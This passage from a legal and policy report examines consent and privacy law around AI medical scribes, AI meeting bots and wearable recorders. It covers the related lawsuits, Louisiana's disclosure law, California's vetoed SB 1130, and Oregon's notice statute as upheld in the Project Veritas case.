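The audio might show whether the patient consented. If the clinician started the app before asking, the recording would include the question and the answer. But a careful clinician asks before recording, so audio without the question proves little. After a month, the audio may no longer exist. Patients may also have trouble getting it. A Washington judge compared exam-room audio to handwritten notes and treated it as administrative material, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients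 don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* (2026). That ruling concerns patients' access to their records, and a plaintiff could still demand the audio as evidence in a lawsuit.

The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. At $5,000 each, that would be over $500 million, but the total would be lower if some of them had consented. Saucedo also wants the charts corrected and a court order barring Sharp from using the tool without proper consent. Sharp has declined to discuss the case, which remained open in April 2026, according to eMarketer's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*.

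### Suits against other health systems

Three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two California health systems that use Abridge, in federal court on April 8, 2026. They say they received no clear notice that an AI platform would record their visits or that the audio would leave the clinic.

The patients sued the health systems, not Abridge, and brought their CIPA claim under section 632. That section applies to a participant who records, so whether the vendor is a tool or an outsider matters much less than it did in the phone-agent cases. The federal Wiretap Act claim is weaker, because the doctor's consent is enough unless the crime-tort exception applies. HIPAA Journal notes that the patients don't allege a HIPAA violation. If the federal claim fails, the case may belong in state court, since the named plaintiffs and defendants are all Californian.

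In November 2026 the suits spread beyond California. O’Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office*, reports a proposed class action in Pittsburgh over the use of Abridge at Allegheny Health Network. The suit relies on Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, which also requires consent from all parties.

The Dayton Children's case is harder for the plaintiffs because Ohio requires only one party's consent. A parent of two patients says nobody told the family about the scribe, which the hospital allegedly used in all types of encounters. The complaint also alleges that Abridge used the conversations to improve its products and that the hospital didn't properly explain this to parents. Van Alstin reports that the hospital strongly disputes the allegations and says it complies with HIPAA. HIPAA compliance would not by itself defeat a claim under recording law.

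eMarketer reports that Abridge publishes scripts clinicians can use to ask for consent. Lawrence and colleagues found that scribe vendors largely leave it to hospitals to get consent, much as Otter leaves it to the account holder. A hospital is better placed to ask than most of Otter's customers because it schedules the visit and can inform patients in advance.

### Few patients refuse in person

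Fewer than 0.5% of patients at Kaiser Permanente in California refused the scribe when clinics used standard signs or spoken explanations, according to an evaluation cited by Lawrence and colleagues. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* describes a palliative-care pilot in which all 21 patients agreed to the scribe.

Surveys find more reluctance:

- *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* (2026) covers 2,202 Stanford patients. Asked about a future visit with the same provider, 73.6% wanted the scribe and 18.9% did not. The question called it a "secure recording AI tool", which may have reassured people, and about 60% of the respondents were at least 70 years old.
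- *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* surveyed 1,893 patients at an academic medical center before it introduced a scribe. *For the record*, a 2026 review, gives the results as 48% favorable, 33% neutral and 19% unfavorable. Only about a fifth of the patients contacted had replied.
- Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026), in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, questioned 55 people in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. Twelve of them (21.8%) preferred that the clinic not use AI at all.

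Roughly a fifth of patients in three rather different surveys were against a scribe, while almost nobody at Kaiser refused one. Some of the gap may come from differences between the patients, or from people who are opposed but don't care enough to object. Social pressure is another likely cause. One physician in the study by Lawrence and colleagues asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" A sign is also easy to miss, and a patient who never noticed it would not be counted as refusing.

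Some clinicians don't ask for consent at all. *For the record* cites a survey in which only 59% of general practitioners routinely sought consent and 66% had read the product's terms and conditions. Consent is also a problem in emergency departments, where a patient may be unconscious or confused.

### Consent falls when patients learn more

Lawrence and colleagues surveyed 103 NYU Langone patients who reported having had a visit with a scribe. After a brief description of the tool, 84 (81.6%) consented to its use. After a longer description that covered its AI features, data storage and corporate involvement, 57 (55.3%) consented, about a third fewer.

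The patients responded to sample wording in a paid survey, without a doctor waiting for an answer. Most had a college degree and spoke English as their first language. The longer wording also combined several facts, so the result doesn't show how much of the fall came from storage, the company's role or any use of the data for training.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that many patients didn't understand how a scribe works. Of the 103 patients, 77 were comfortable with their doctor using one, but 61 did not want the vendor to have their data. At least 35 of them must have held both views, even though a typical scribe has to send the conversation to the vendor to produce a note.

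A clinic therefore has an incentive to keep its explanation short, but a short explanation gives it weaker legal protection. In *Busby*, callers who were told that a television company would record them had not, by that notice alone, agreed to the vendor's own use of the calls. Similarly, a patient who is told only that an app will help with the notes has not clearly agreed to a month of storage on the vendor's servers, and even less clearly to product development.

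One doctor in the Toronto study estimated that introducing the scribe to a new patient took 2 to 5 minutes of a 10-to-15-minute visit, and couldn't confidently answer patients' questions about where the data went. In the fracture clinic, 43.6% of patients wanted to be asked for consent every time the clinic used the tool, while 10.9% preferred to agree once for all future visits.

Lawrence and colleagues recommend sending the details before the appointment, for example through the patient portal, and confirming consent in the room. This would save time and make refusal less awkward, though some patients will agree to an online form without reading it.

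### A former doctor's bot at hospital rounds

In Ontario, Otter's meeting bot disclosed patients' information even though the person who had installed it wasn't at the meeting. The hospital had not approved the bot as a scribe.

A physician left the hospital in June 2023 but stayed on the invitation list for its online hepatology rounds, where doctors discuss liver patients. In September 2024 he installed Otter and gave it access to his calendar. The bot joined the rounds on September 23 without him. Scassa recounts in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the bot then emailed a summary, with a link to the full transcript, to all 65 people on the invitation. Both contained sensitive health information about seven patients.

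The province's privacy commissioner addressed the breach in a letter dated October 27, 2025, according to Carters' *Provincial Regulator Weighs in on AI Transcription Tools After Hospital Privacy Breach* (2026). Canadian HR Reporter's *AI bot sends confidential info to Ontario hospital patients* describes the "two critical security gaps" the commissioner found: the physician had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organizer hadn't removed him when he left.

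The hospital told staff to remove Otter and similar tools from devices with access to hospital accounts. The physician confirmed that he had deleted the hospital's material from his own accounts and devices. The hospital also directed him to ask Otter to delete what it had recorded, but he did not respond, according to the commissioner's letter as published by the AI Incident Database. The hospital said it notified five of the seven patients by letter in December 2024.

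Removing the physician from the invitation would have kept the bot out, and so would a host who admitted only people they recognized. A better consent script would not have helped, because the physician wasn't there to ask anyone. A one-party consent rule would not have protected him either, since he was not a party to the conversation. The difficulty over deletion shows that a hospital has less control over a recording when it is held in an individual's account that no hospital contract covers.

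### Louisiana's disclosure law

Louisiana's governor signed House Bill 475 on June 2, 2026, and it took effect on August 1. The enacted law, the Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 649* (2026), requires a licensed healthcare professional to "verbally disclose" the use of a recording device, software or service before recording any part of an appointment for AI to transcribe. The caption in the official bill history, the Louisiana Legislature's *HB475* (2026), describes a stricter rule, under which a provider must obtain a patient's consent before recording a visit.

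The act doesn't require the patient to agree, or the professional to stop recording if the patient objects. It also leaves Louisiana's one-party rule unchanged, as Recording Law's *Louisiana HB 475* (2026) explains. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters* advises clinics to decide in advance how to handle objections.

In Louisiana, a professional who says nothing may face discipline from a licensing board, but is immune from civil liability unless the failure amounts to gross negligence or willful misconduct. A patient in Saucedo's position could complain to the board, but would probably recover nothing if the doctor had simply forgotten. In California, that patient can claim $5,000 without proving a loss.

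The act still requires professionals to tell patients verbally that the tool is in use, which the one-party rule did not. A sign in the waiting room isn't enough. A patient who hears the disclosure can object or avoid a subject. But the professional need not mention the vendor, the storage period or any AI training, so the disclosure resembles the brief description that most of the NYU patients accepted.

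### More attention, but some patients hold back

*What AI scribes mean for Cleveland patients* (Hack, 2026) reports that hospitals in the city say scribes give doctors more time with patients. In the Toronto study, 10 of the 17 doctors said that a scribe helped them listen and engage, and 12 described a lighter mental load. Huang and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, cite less stress and burnout, significantly less after-hours paperwork, and modest gains in efficiency during visits.

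Some of the work only moves to later in the day. All 17 doctors described the burden of correcting transcription errors, and five said they remembered patients less well. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of Abridge with human scribes across 710 encounters, in which doctors using the AI spent more time in their notes. Most doctors have no human scribe, so this is a demanding comparison, but it suggests that the time saved depends on what the tool replaces.

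Information that patients withhold is harder to measure because it appears in neither the note nor the recording. In the NYU survey, 63.1% expected to behave no differently at a routine physical, but 35.0% said they would likely censor themselves about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illegal activity. At the fracture clinic, 29.6% thought they would be less open and 44.4% disagreed. These are predictions, and people may talk more freely during a visit than they expect. Still, seven of the Toronto doctors described patients becoming more guarded, including one man who wanted the scribe off even after his doctor promised to delete the recording.

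One Toronto doctor said that mental health patients felt "more heard" now that nobody was typing, but more than a third of the NYU patients expected to hold something back about their mental health. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health providers increasingly use AI to record visits, despite concerns among patients and practitioners.

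Lawrence and colleagues suggest letting patients accept a scribe for routine visits and decline it for sensitive ones. That is a sensible default, but a visit about a sore knee can turn to the patient's drinking, and the clinician then has to notice the change and offer to turn the scribe off.

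## Wearable recorders and California's vetoed bill

People wear recorders into cafés, offices and other people's homes, where others may not realize that a band or a pair of glasses can record them. A clinic that uses an ambient scribe, by contrast, knows when the tool is running and can warn patients before they arrive. By late 2026 Amazon, Apple and Meta all sold wearables that could record. Plaud and Pocket made card-sized note-takers and Friend made an AI pendant, according to a CNBC report carried in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026), in *Нові пристрої зі штучним інтелектом можуть наражати користувачів на небезпеку*.

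### When the devices listen and what they keep

Amazon put the Bee Frontier, a band for the wrist or clothing, on sale on October 15, 2026. The same day, it announced the Bee Eclipse, which attaches magnetically to the back of a phone, but gave no release date (Rao, *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*, 2026). They cost $75 and $100. *Bee Here Now* (Siegler, 2026) describes a device with one button and no speaker. It listens to the wearer and everyone the wearer talks to, then puts summaries and suggested tasks in an app.

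Apple (2026) announced two features for the Apple Watch Series 12 on September 9. Siri Recap takes notes on conversations through the day, and Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of conversation as text. Both entered a developer beta on November 3, and Apple had not said when it would release them to the public, as Rijo reported in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (2026).

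The Friend pendant listens continuously and sends comments on what it hears to the wearer's phone. Meta's smart glasses are much more common. The Associated Press put their 2025 sales at more than 7 million (Austin, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*, 2026).

The table gives the makers' own accounts, drawn largely from Apple's support page and Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair*. The 15-minute limit comes from BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare*, which describes an earlier version of the Bee.

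| Product | When it listens | What it keeps | Where it processes speech | What others can notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | While switched on; the earlier model stopped after 15 minutes of silence | Transcripts and summaries, but no audio | In a secure environment that Amazon says nobody can look into | An indicator light |
| Siri Recap | While switched on, or on a schedule set by time or place | Summaries, which can delete themselves within seven days unless the wearer saves them | On the watch and iPhone, then on Apple's servers | No signal meant for them |
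| Live Rewind | Continuously, into a short buffer; text appears when the wearer double-presses the crown | A snippet that vanishes about 30 seconds after the screen dims, unless saved | On the watch and iPhone | A chime, a full-screen animation and a microphone symbol |
| Meta's glasses | On a voice command or button press | Photos and videos, on the glasses until the wearer imports them | Requests to Meta AI go to Meta | A white light for photos and videos saved to the gallery |

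Siegler mentions that Bee can also make recordings, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that it stores no audio. His Bee also identified family members by name, though he had never entered their voices, and he doesn't say how. If the software recognizes returning voices, it raises the same voiceprint questions as Fireflies.

Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud division, argues that Bee's light and consent prompt inform the wearer but not the other people being recorded (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon’s new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem*). Amazon replied by pointing to automatic shutoff and reminders to ask permission. These measures depend on the wearer or on silence, so neither notifies bystanders that they are being recorded.

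Amazon also has a commercial interest in the conversations. TechRadar's *Amazon's new Bee AI device can turn every conversation* reports that the company promises shopping recommendations based on what Bee learns about its user. A friend who mentions needing a coat could prompt a recommendation without having used Bee.

### Inside Siri Recap

Apple has published the most detailed account of how its product handles speech. Siri Recap works in these steps:

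1. The watch's microphone sends sound to the Secure Exclave, an isolated part of the chip that the operating system, apps and Apple can't read.
2. The watch encrypts the detected speech and sends it to the same kind of compartment on the wearer's iPhone.
3. The iPhone transcribes the speech and condenses the text to less than half its length, removing filler words and signs of tone.
4. It sends the condensed text to Private Cloud Compute, a group of Apple servers that Apple says it can't look into and that store nothing.
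5. A language model there writes a title and key points and returns them to the iPhone and watch.

The wearer never gets a transcript, but one exists briefly in the third step. Apple also leaves out speaker labels, although a name spoken in the conversation can appear in the summary. It filters out certain sensitive details, such as financial data, but warns that the filter may miss some.

Glenn Fleishman, a technology writer who has studied Apple's security for nearly 30 years, found these protections sound. In Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026), he notes that outside researchers can inspect the cloud system and that one earned $150,000 for finding a flaw in it. He worries instead that other people in the room get no obvious disclosure.

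Apple's design could help it under the capability test, which most cloud services would probably fail after *Torres*. Apple does most processing on the customer's devices and says it can't read what reaches its servers. Few of the other companies sued so far could make that argument.

It benefits the wearer much less. Under section 632, whether the other person agreed doesn't depend on how well the manufacturer protects the result.

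Live Rewind plays a chime, even when the watch is on silent, but only after the wearer has pressed the crown. By then, the 15 seconds of speech are already in the buffer. A bystander who hears the chime can stop talking or object, but it is too late for them to give prior consent to the capture of what they have just said.

### How the law protects speech in person

In-person speech counts as an "oral communication" under the Wiretap Act, or a "confidential communication" under section 632, only if there is a justified expectation of privacy. Federal law requires the consent of only one participant, and a wearer who takes part in the conversation can give it, so the federal rule matters mainly when the device picks up conversations the wearer is not part of.

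Section 632 doesn't protect speakers who may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record them. Either expectation is enough, so in a public place, a remark that a waiter can overhear may fall outside the section even if neither speaker imagined that a watch was recording it.

A woman talks to a friend in a busy café while her wearable recorder is running. Federal law allows the recording because she is a party to the conversation. Under California's section 632, her friend has to show that the conversation was confidential. That is difficult if people at the next table could follow it, and easier if the two sat in an empty corner and spoke quietly.

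The one-party rule doesn't protect the wearer if she records people at the next table, because she isn't part of their conversation and none of them has consented. But if they talk loudly enough for her to hear, they probably have no justified expectation of privacy for the Wiretap Act to protect. If the microphone picks up speech too quiet for her to hear, their expectation was reasonable and she may have intercepted an oral communication.

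Apple has tried to limit this risk. Siri Recap prioritizes the conversation most audible to the wearer and ones she seems to be taking part in. But she doesn't have to take part, since Apple says the feature will summarize a lecture in an otherwise quiet room.

Siegler's experience at a hotel bar shows why someone might want such a record. The hotel charged him for a drink he hadn't ordered, and Bee's summary of his conversation with the bartender supported his memory of it. The conversation probably wasn't confidential as California law defines the term, because it took place across a public bar. The bartender might still have reason to complain, because Siegler says the summaries may not be completely accurate, and if Bee kept no audio, there was nothing to check this one against.

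In an office, a salary review behind a closed door is almost certainly confidential. Conversations in an open-plan office are harder to classify because colleagues can hear one another. The California Supreme Court considered an early wearable recorder in *Sanders v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), in which a reporter took a job at a telephone-psychic company and filmed her co-workers with a camera hidden in her hat. A jury found that the parties could reasonably have expected someone to overhear the conversation, which defeated the section 632 claim. The court still let a co-worker sue for intrusion, an ordinary privacy tort, reasoning that a person can expect colleagues to hear a remark without expecting a stranger to film it secretly.

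*Sanders* fits wearable recorders better than section 632 does, because it treats being overheard and being recorded as different harms. But under *Sanders* a plaintiff has to prove a highly offensive intrusion and can't simply claim $5,000. A colleague's summary of lunchtime chatter might not count as highly offensive.

**A home.** People speaking in a private home have the strongest expectation of privacy of the three settings. In California, a host who uses a device to take notes on a dinner conversation without telling the guests probably violates section 632, if note-taking without stored audio counts as recording or eavesdropping (a question Granola's app also raises). Federal law permits this, but not if the host leaves a Bee clipped to a jacket in the hall and two guests talk beside it, because neither guest has consented and the host is not part of their conversation.

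### Other states, and who would be liable

Some all-party states word their laws more broadly than California does. Massachusetts defines an interception device as equipment able to transmit, receive, amplify or record a communication, and defines a communication's contents to include its substance and meaning. Colin Zick, a privacy lawyer at Foley Hoag, told CNBC that this language could cover a device that continuously receives speech and writes a summary, even if it saves no sound.

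New Hampshire's statute covers "aural or other acquisition" of a conversation's contents, much like the federal definition, but the state requires everyone's consent. Daniel Pi, who teaches law at the University of New Hampshire, thinks Apple's features could count as interception there. If he is right, a customer could break state law by turning on a feature that came with the watch. Pi considers prosecution unlikely if nobody was harmed, and notes it may be hard to prove the feature was on.

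*New Hampshire DOJ Examines Apple Watch's Live Rewind and Siri Recap* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Justice has since contacted Apple about both features. The inquiry does not establish that either is unlawful.

Pi and Zick both think the greater legal risk may fall on the wearer, who chose to turn the feature on. But suing individual wearers would be impractical for most bystanders, because they would have to learn that the device was running, and Apple's design leaves no recording for a court to demand. The maker is the only defendant worth a class action, and it can argue that the customer decided to listen.

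### When a device listens uninvited

That defense isn't available if the wearer never told the device to listen. In October 2026, a user of Meta's glasses filed a proposed class action in a California federal court. He alleges that the glasses recorded several of his communications even though he hadn't said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. Meta tells customers that the glasses are "active on your command only".

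The plaintiff is a customer, so Meta may argue, as it did successfully in *Robinson*, that he accepted its terms. But his allegation could support a stronger federal claim than most of those against AI note-takers. If he didn't turn on the recording and the other speaker didn't know about it, no party consented at the time, so he would not need the crime-tort exception. A bystander in the same recording would have an even stronger claim because they accepted no terms.

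Apple, Google and Amazon faced similar complaints about their voice assistants. Users said Siri and Google Assistant activated by mistake and recorded private conversations. Apple agreed to settle for $95 million and Google for $68 million, both without admitting wrongdoing. Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay a $25 million penalty over Alexa, but the government's case concerned how long it kept children's recordings and whether it honored requests to delete them. None of these outcomes decided whether an accidental activation is an interception.

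The difficulty in such cases is intent, which both the Wiretap Act and section 632 require. A company can say that it never meant its device to mistake a stray word for a command. Plaintiffs answer that a company intends the result if it knows its device regularly makes this mistake and keeps what the device records. The Meta suit may produce a ruling on this point, though the earlier settlements suggest it may not. Siri Recap and Bee don't wait for a command, so the dispute over them is about consent rather than intent.

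Meta also faces a federal class action over its advertising. According to LexisNexis, the plaintiffs say that slogans such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" contradict its policy of letting people review footage that customers share with Meta AI. Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* reports that the Texas attorney general began investigating in May 2026 whether the glasses unlawfully record people or collect biometric data.

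### What Senate Bill 1130 would have done

California's legislature tried to deal with the devices directly. State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes wrote Senate Bill 1130 with secret filming in mind, and said that many people don't know that glasses can record. CalMatters' *SB 1130* (2026) gives the official summary of the bill as passed. It had four main rules:

- Nobody could use a wearable recording device to capture sound or video of another person in a place of business, where that person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, without the person's explicit consent.
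- Nobody could disable a light, sound or other indicator that showed the device was capturing.
- From January 1, 2028, nobody could make or sell a wearable recording device in the state unless its indicator was prominent enough to alert "a reasonable person in the vicinity".
- Nobody could sell or acquire technology intended mainly for disabling indicators.

Breaking either of the first two rules would have been a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $1,500, up to a year in jail, or both. A knowing violation of the sales rules would have carried a civil penalty of up to $2,500. The bill exempted hearing aids, communication devices, and other uses that support a disabled person's daily activities from the first two rules. A person with hearing loss could therefore have used Live Rewind in a pharmacy without asking, and someone with a memory impairment could perhaps have used Siri Recap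 the same way.

The consent rule applied only in a "place of business." Before the final vote, Workplace Privacy Report quoted a definition of that term as an office or retail establishment where the public receives goods or services. This definition includes a doctor's office or a changing room but excludes homes, sidewalks and probably a company's internal meetings. A café would qualify, but a customer at a crowded table would still have to show an expectation of privacy.

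California already had a stronger law against secretly recording conversations. Section 632 applies anywhere, carries a fine of up to $2,500 and lets the injured person sue. The bill would have added video and required explicit rather than implied consent. A customer who saw a recording light and kept talking to the pharmacist might have no claim under section 632, but the bill would still have required her explicit consent.

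The bill's main innovation was its indicator rules. Apple would have had to add a signal to Siri Recap that others could notice, and Amazon would have had to defend Bee's light against the criticism that it benefits only the wearer. Meta would have had to address its glasses' microphones as well as their camera. Meta promises a light when the glasses capture photos and videos for the gallery (Meta, 2026), but Biometric Update points out that this is narrower than promising a light whenever the cameras or microphones are on.

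That gap may matter more later. According to Biometric Update, the Financial Times reported that Meta has an internal prototype that would record audio continuously and take a photograph every few seconds, possibly with the light off. Meta has not announced any plan to sell it.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. He agreed that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response" (Sataua, 2026, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*), but objected that the bill defined wearable devices too broadly. He wrote that including some smartwatches and other common devices could create "significant confusion and unintended consequences". He added that California already bans secret recording in private places and of confidential communications. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, had opposed the bill on similar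 grounds.

Newsom had a point about the definition. The version quoted by Workplace Privacy Report covered anything worn on or attached to the body that could record sound or video, or merely "transmit" it to another device. Wireless earbuds transmit sound to a phone during every call. Read literally, the 2028 rule would have required them to alert passers-by whenever their microphones picked up sound from the street.

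The same wording may also have been too narrow, because it excluded devices "held by the user" and the Bee Eclipse attaches to a phone. The Frontier would have needed a prominent indicator, but the Eclipse, which has much the same purpose, might not have. A definition based on what a product does with other people's speech would have avoided both problems.

His second objection is weaker. The laws he cited punish people who record secretly, but they neither require manufacturers to make recording noticeable nor forbid wearers from disabling the light. Someone who never learns they were recorded can't invoke section 632, however severe its penalties.

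CalMatters lists the bill's status since September 30 as "Consideration of Governor's veto pending". The legislature could have overridden the veto by a two-thirds vote of each house, but CalMatters records no override before the two-year session ended on November 30. Reviving the proposal now requires a new bill. Reyes's office didn't tell Fortune whether she would introduce one, and Newsom's office would not say whether he would support a narrower version.

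Sataua reports that Louisiana instead enacted a law in 2026, separate from its act on medical visits, that requires smart-glasses users to notify the people they are talking to when they record or transcribe. LexisNexis described the bill, before it passed, as covering conversations with a reasonable expectation of privacy and making violators liable for damages. The bill had extensive exceptions, including for people recording in their own homes and for recordings made to preserve evidence. Because the duty falls on the wearer, the law works only if the wearer is conscientious or the other person finds out. In October a Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill that is closer to California's and would require visible indicators.

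Some places now restrict AI glasses themselves instead of relying on the maker or the wearer. New York banned them from all its state courthouses in July 2026, according to Workplace Privacy Report, and England and Wales announced in August that court staff would confiscate them at the door. Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) reports that the British pub chain Wetherspoon has restricted them too. Staff can easily enforce a ban on glasses with a visible camera, but they would struggle to enforce one on a recording watch that looks like any other watch.

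### Do people notice a recording light?

SB 1130 was based on the assumption that a good enough indicator would alert people nearby, and Meta makes a similar assumption. The company says it tested its indicator light for brightness and blinking, and that people know such lights from other electronics, "like a laptop camera".

Research on laptop cameras gives little support to that comparison. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee, Egelman and colleagues ran laboratory experiments in which a webcam's light came on while people worked on a task. Only 45% noticed the light when working on the computer, and 5% noticed it when working on paper in front of the same computer.

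A bystander's position is somewhat different. People usually look at the face of someone they are talking to, so they may notice a blinking light on a pair of glasses more often than one above a screen. A wristband or jacket clip is further from where they look. Daylight, distance and poor eyesight would all reduce the number of people who notice the light. The study is also more than ten years old, and it concerned a device in front of its own user, who had good reason to care what it was doing.

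The same researchers then tested a new indicator displayed on the screen itself, which 93% of people noticed during computer work and 59% during the paper task. That result favors the bill's wording, which required an indicator that would alert a reasonable person. If the bill had required only a light, a manufacturer could have complied with a dim one. But the bill's summary doesn't specify what share of people must notice the indicator or who would run the test. During the paper task, when people were looking elsewhere, 41% still missed the better indicator.

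Bystanders may also notice a recording light without understanding it. Koelle, Wolf and Boll, in *Beyond LED Status Lights* (2018), started from the view that such lights on body-worn cameras are too hard to notice, understand and trust. They developed alternatives in eight design sessions and had 12 specialists assess them. The specialists' judgments don't show how many ordinary bystanders misread a light. Meta's conduct suggests that some do. Outlook Business' *Meta AI glasses update targets covert recording* reports that the company began a campaign in August 2026 to explain what its light means.

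Wearers can also cover the light. Meta disables the camera when it detects an obstruction, and its August update stops a recording if the wearer covers the light partway through. The company acknowledges that some people have destroyed the light. SB 1130 would have made destroying the light a crime in California. Meta can only detect tampering, remove advertisements for it and sue the sellers.

For transcription devices, sound may be a better signal than light. Meta says a noise loud enough to reach people at a distance isn't practical, which is reasonable for a camera that can film across a street. But people in a conversation are usually within a few feet of each other, and Apple already makes the watch chime for Live Rewind. A chime at the start of each Siri Recap would at least sound before any words were captured. It would have to repeat whenever someone new joined the conversation,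 though, and a wearer who heard it twenty times a day might well turn the feature off.

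## Oregon's notice law and the right to record

The wiretap suits over AI transcription depend on a state's power to punish people for recording a conversation. The First Amendment's protection of speech and the press limits that power. A court struck down Illinois's all-party consent law on this ground in 2014, but Oregon's law, one of the strictest on in-person recording, survived a challenge in January 2025. The two rulings suggest how far a new consent law can go.

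### Phone calls, conversations and the exceptions

Oregon's recording statute, as amended by *House Bill 2129* (2023), treats phone calls and "conversations" differently. Anyone taking part in a phone call may record it, and an outsider needs only one participant's consent. In a conversation, nobody may use a device to obtain any part of what people say unless all participants "are specifically informed", but they don't have to agree. Breaking the rule is a misdemeanor, though prosecutions are rare.

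In Oregon's notice law, "conversation" originally meant people talking face to face. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2459* (2021) added video calls. The bill's sponsor, Nathanson, described them as the substitute for meeting in person (*HB 2459*, 2021). A salesperson in Portland can therefore secretly transcribe a phone call with a customer, but generally has to tell the customer before transcribing a video call.

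Oregon's wording is broader than section 632 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act in two ways. It forbids "obtaining" a conversation, so Granola would gain little by arguing that it keeps no audio. It also applies whether or not anyone expects privacy. Someone who secretly transcribes a friend in a busy café breaks the Oregon rule even if people at the next table can hear every word.

The main exceptions are:

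| Situation | Who may record without specifically informing everyone |
|---|---|
| At home | A telephone subscriber or a member of the subscriber's family |
| Public meetings, speeches, rallies and regular classes | Anyone, if the device is in view or the event is on video |
| Private meetings | Anyone, if all the others knew or should have known about the recording, and the device is in view or the meeting is on video |
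| A felony that endangers human life | Anyone |
| A police officer on duty | Anyone lawfully present who records openly and can hear the conversation unaided |
| Alleged lawbreaking on a video call | A participant, or someone with one participant's consent, who reasonably believes the recording may serve as evidence in a legal proceeding |

The private-meeting exception could protect someone who uses Otter's visible bot, since the other participants arguably should have known about it. The exception would not protect a Granola user who gave no notice.

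The home exception may be much broader than it appears. Oregon Realtors' *Recording Conversations* (2024) reports that a 2019 appeals ruling, *State v. Evensen*, applied it to anyone who subscribes to a telephone service and records at home. Read literally, the ruling would let remote workers secretly transcribe video meetings at home. A court might resist this result because it would undo much of the 2021 amendment. The exception covers only subscribers and their families, so it may not protect a software vendor.

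The timing of the notice also matters. In a 1978 case summarized in OregonLaws' *Certain intercepted communications inadmissible*, an officer told a driver about the tape two minutes into their conversation. The appeals court treated admitting the part recorded before the warning as a harmless error. Granola's optional chat message has the same weakness, since it appears only after transcription starts.

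### Why the Ninth Circuit upheld the law

Project Veritas, a conservative group known for undercover videos, sued Oregon officials in 2020. It wanted its reporters to secretly record conversations they took part in while investigating protests in Portland and alleged corruption in the state's public-records offices. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel struck down Oregon's notice law 2–1 in *Project Veritas v. Schmidt* (2023). Eleven of the court's judges then reheard the case, and nine of them upheld the law in *Project Veritas v. Michael Schmidt* (2025).

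Judge Morgan Christen, writing for the majority, first held that the recordings Project Veritas planned to make were protected speech. She reasoned that if the Constitution protected only the finished recording, a state could suppress it by banning an earlier step, just as a government that couldn't ban a movie could ban the film used to make it. But she limited the holding to the group's planned newsworthy recordings.

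The next issue was how strictly to review the law. If a law singles out speech for its subject or message, the state must show that the law is necessary to serve a compelling interest. Oregon conceded it could not meet that test. A content-neutral law only has to be narrowly tailored to a significant interest and leave people other adequate ways to communicate.

Project Veritas argued that the law was not neutral because people could record on-duty police, but not other officials, without an announcement. Christen replied that the police exception depends on who is taking part and how the recording is made, not on what the conversation is about. The felony exception likewise depends on when someone records. She therefore concluded that the law was neutral and applied the easier test.

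Oregon's interest was ensuring that people know when someone is recording them. Project Veritas argued that a speaker loses little privacy when the person recording would have heard the words anyway. The majority disagreed, because people can store a recording indefinitely, replay it, edit it selectively and spread it widely. Christen added that people can now use secret recordings to make convincing audio deepfakes.

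She found the law well tailored mainly because it requires notice rather than consent. A person who knows about the recording can choose whether to speak, and the reporter can record without asking permission. Reporters can also still go undercover and write down what they hear, as Nellie Bly did in the 19th century to expose conditions in an asylum.

### The dissent and the Supreme Court

Judge Kenneth Lee, joined by Judge Daniel Collins, argued that the law covers far too much. Under it, a passerby who records a mayor shouting a racial slur in the street commits a crime unless she first announces the recording. Nobody there has a reasonable expectation of privacy, and Oregon could have limited its law to conversations where someone does. The majority considered such cases marginal, and reasoned that they did not outweigh the law's many valid uses and that a court could deal with them individually.

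Lee also thought the police exception plainly depended on the subject of the conversation. In Lee's example, someone may openly record an officer questioning a suspect in a coffee shop, but not the same officer chatting about a television show at the counter. The example is weaker than it seems, because an officer who talks about television during a traffic stop is still on duty.

His objection about phone calls is stronger. If Oregon wants people to know when someone records them, it is odd that the state lets any participant secretly record a call, which is usually more private than an argument in a store. Christen's opinion doesn't answer this directly. A legislature may deal with one part of a problem at a time, but the exception for calls makes Oregon's stated interest less convincing.

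Project Veritas asked for review of the decision, but the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) refused on October 6, 2025, listing the case under its new name, *Project Veritas v. Vasquez*. The justices gave no reasons and noted no dissents, according to The Hill's *Project Veritas's challenge to Oregon secret recording law turned away*. The refusal leaves Oregon's law in place, but it is not a ruling on the merits, so courts outside the Ninth Circuit's western states can disagree with the decision. In 2021 the Court had also declined to hear the group's challenge to a Massachusetts law (SCOTUSblog's *Project Veritas Action Fund v. Rollins* (2021)). Judge Mark Bennett pointed out in a separate opinion in the Oregon case that the Supreme Court had never ruled on secret audio recording as speech.

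### Illinois strikes down its law and rewrites it

Illinois made it a felony to record any conversation without everyone's consent. A 1994 amendment applied the rule even to conversations that nobody meant to be private. The state's supreme court struck the law down in two decisions on March 20, 2014.

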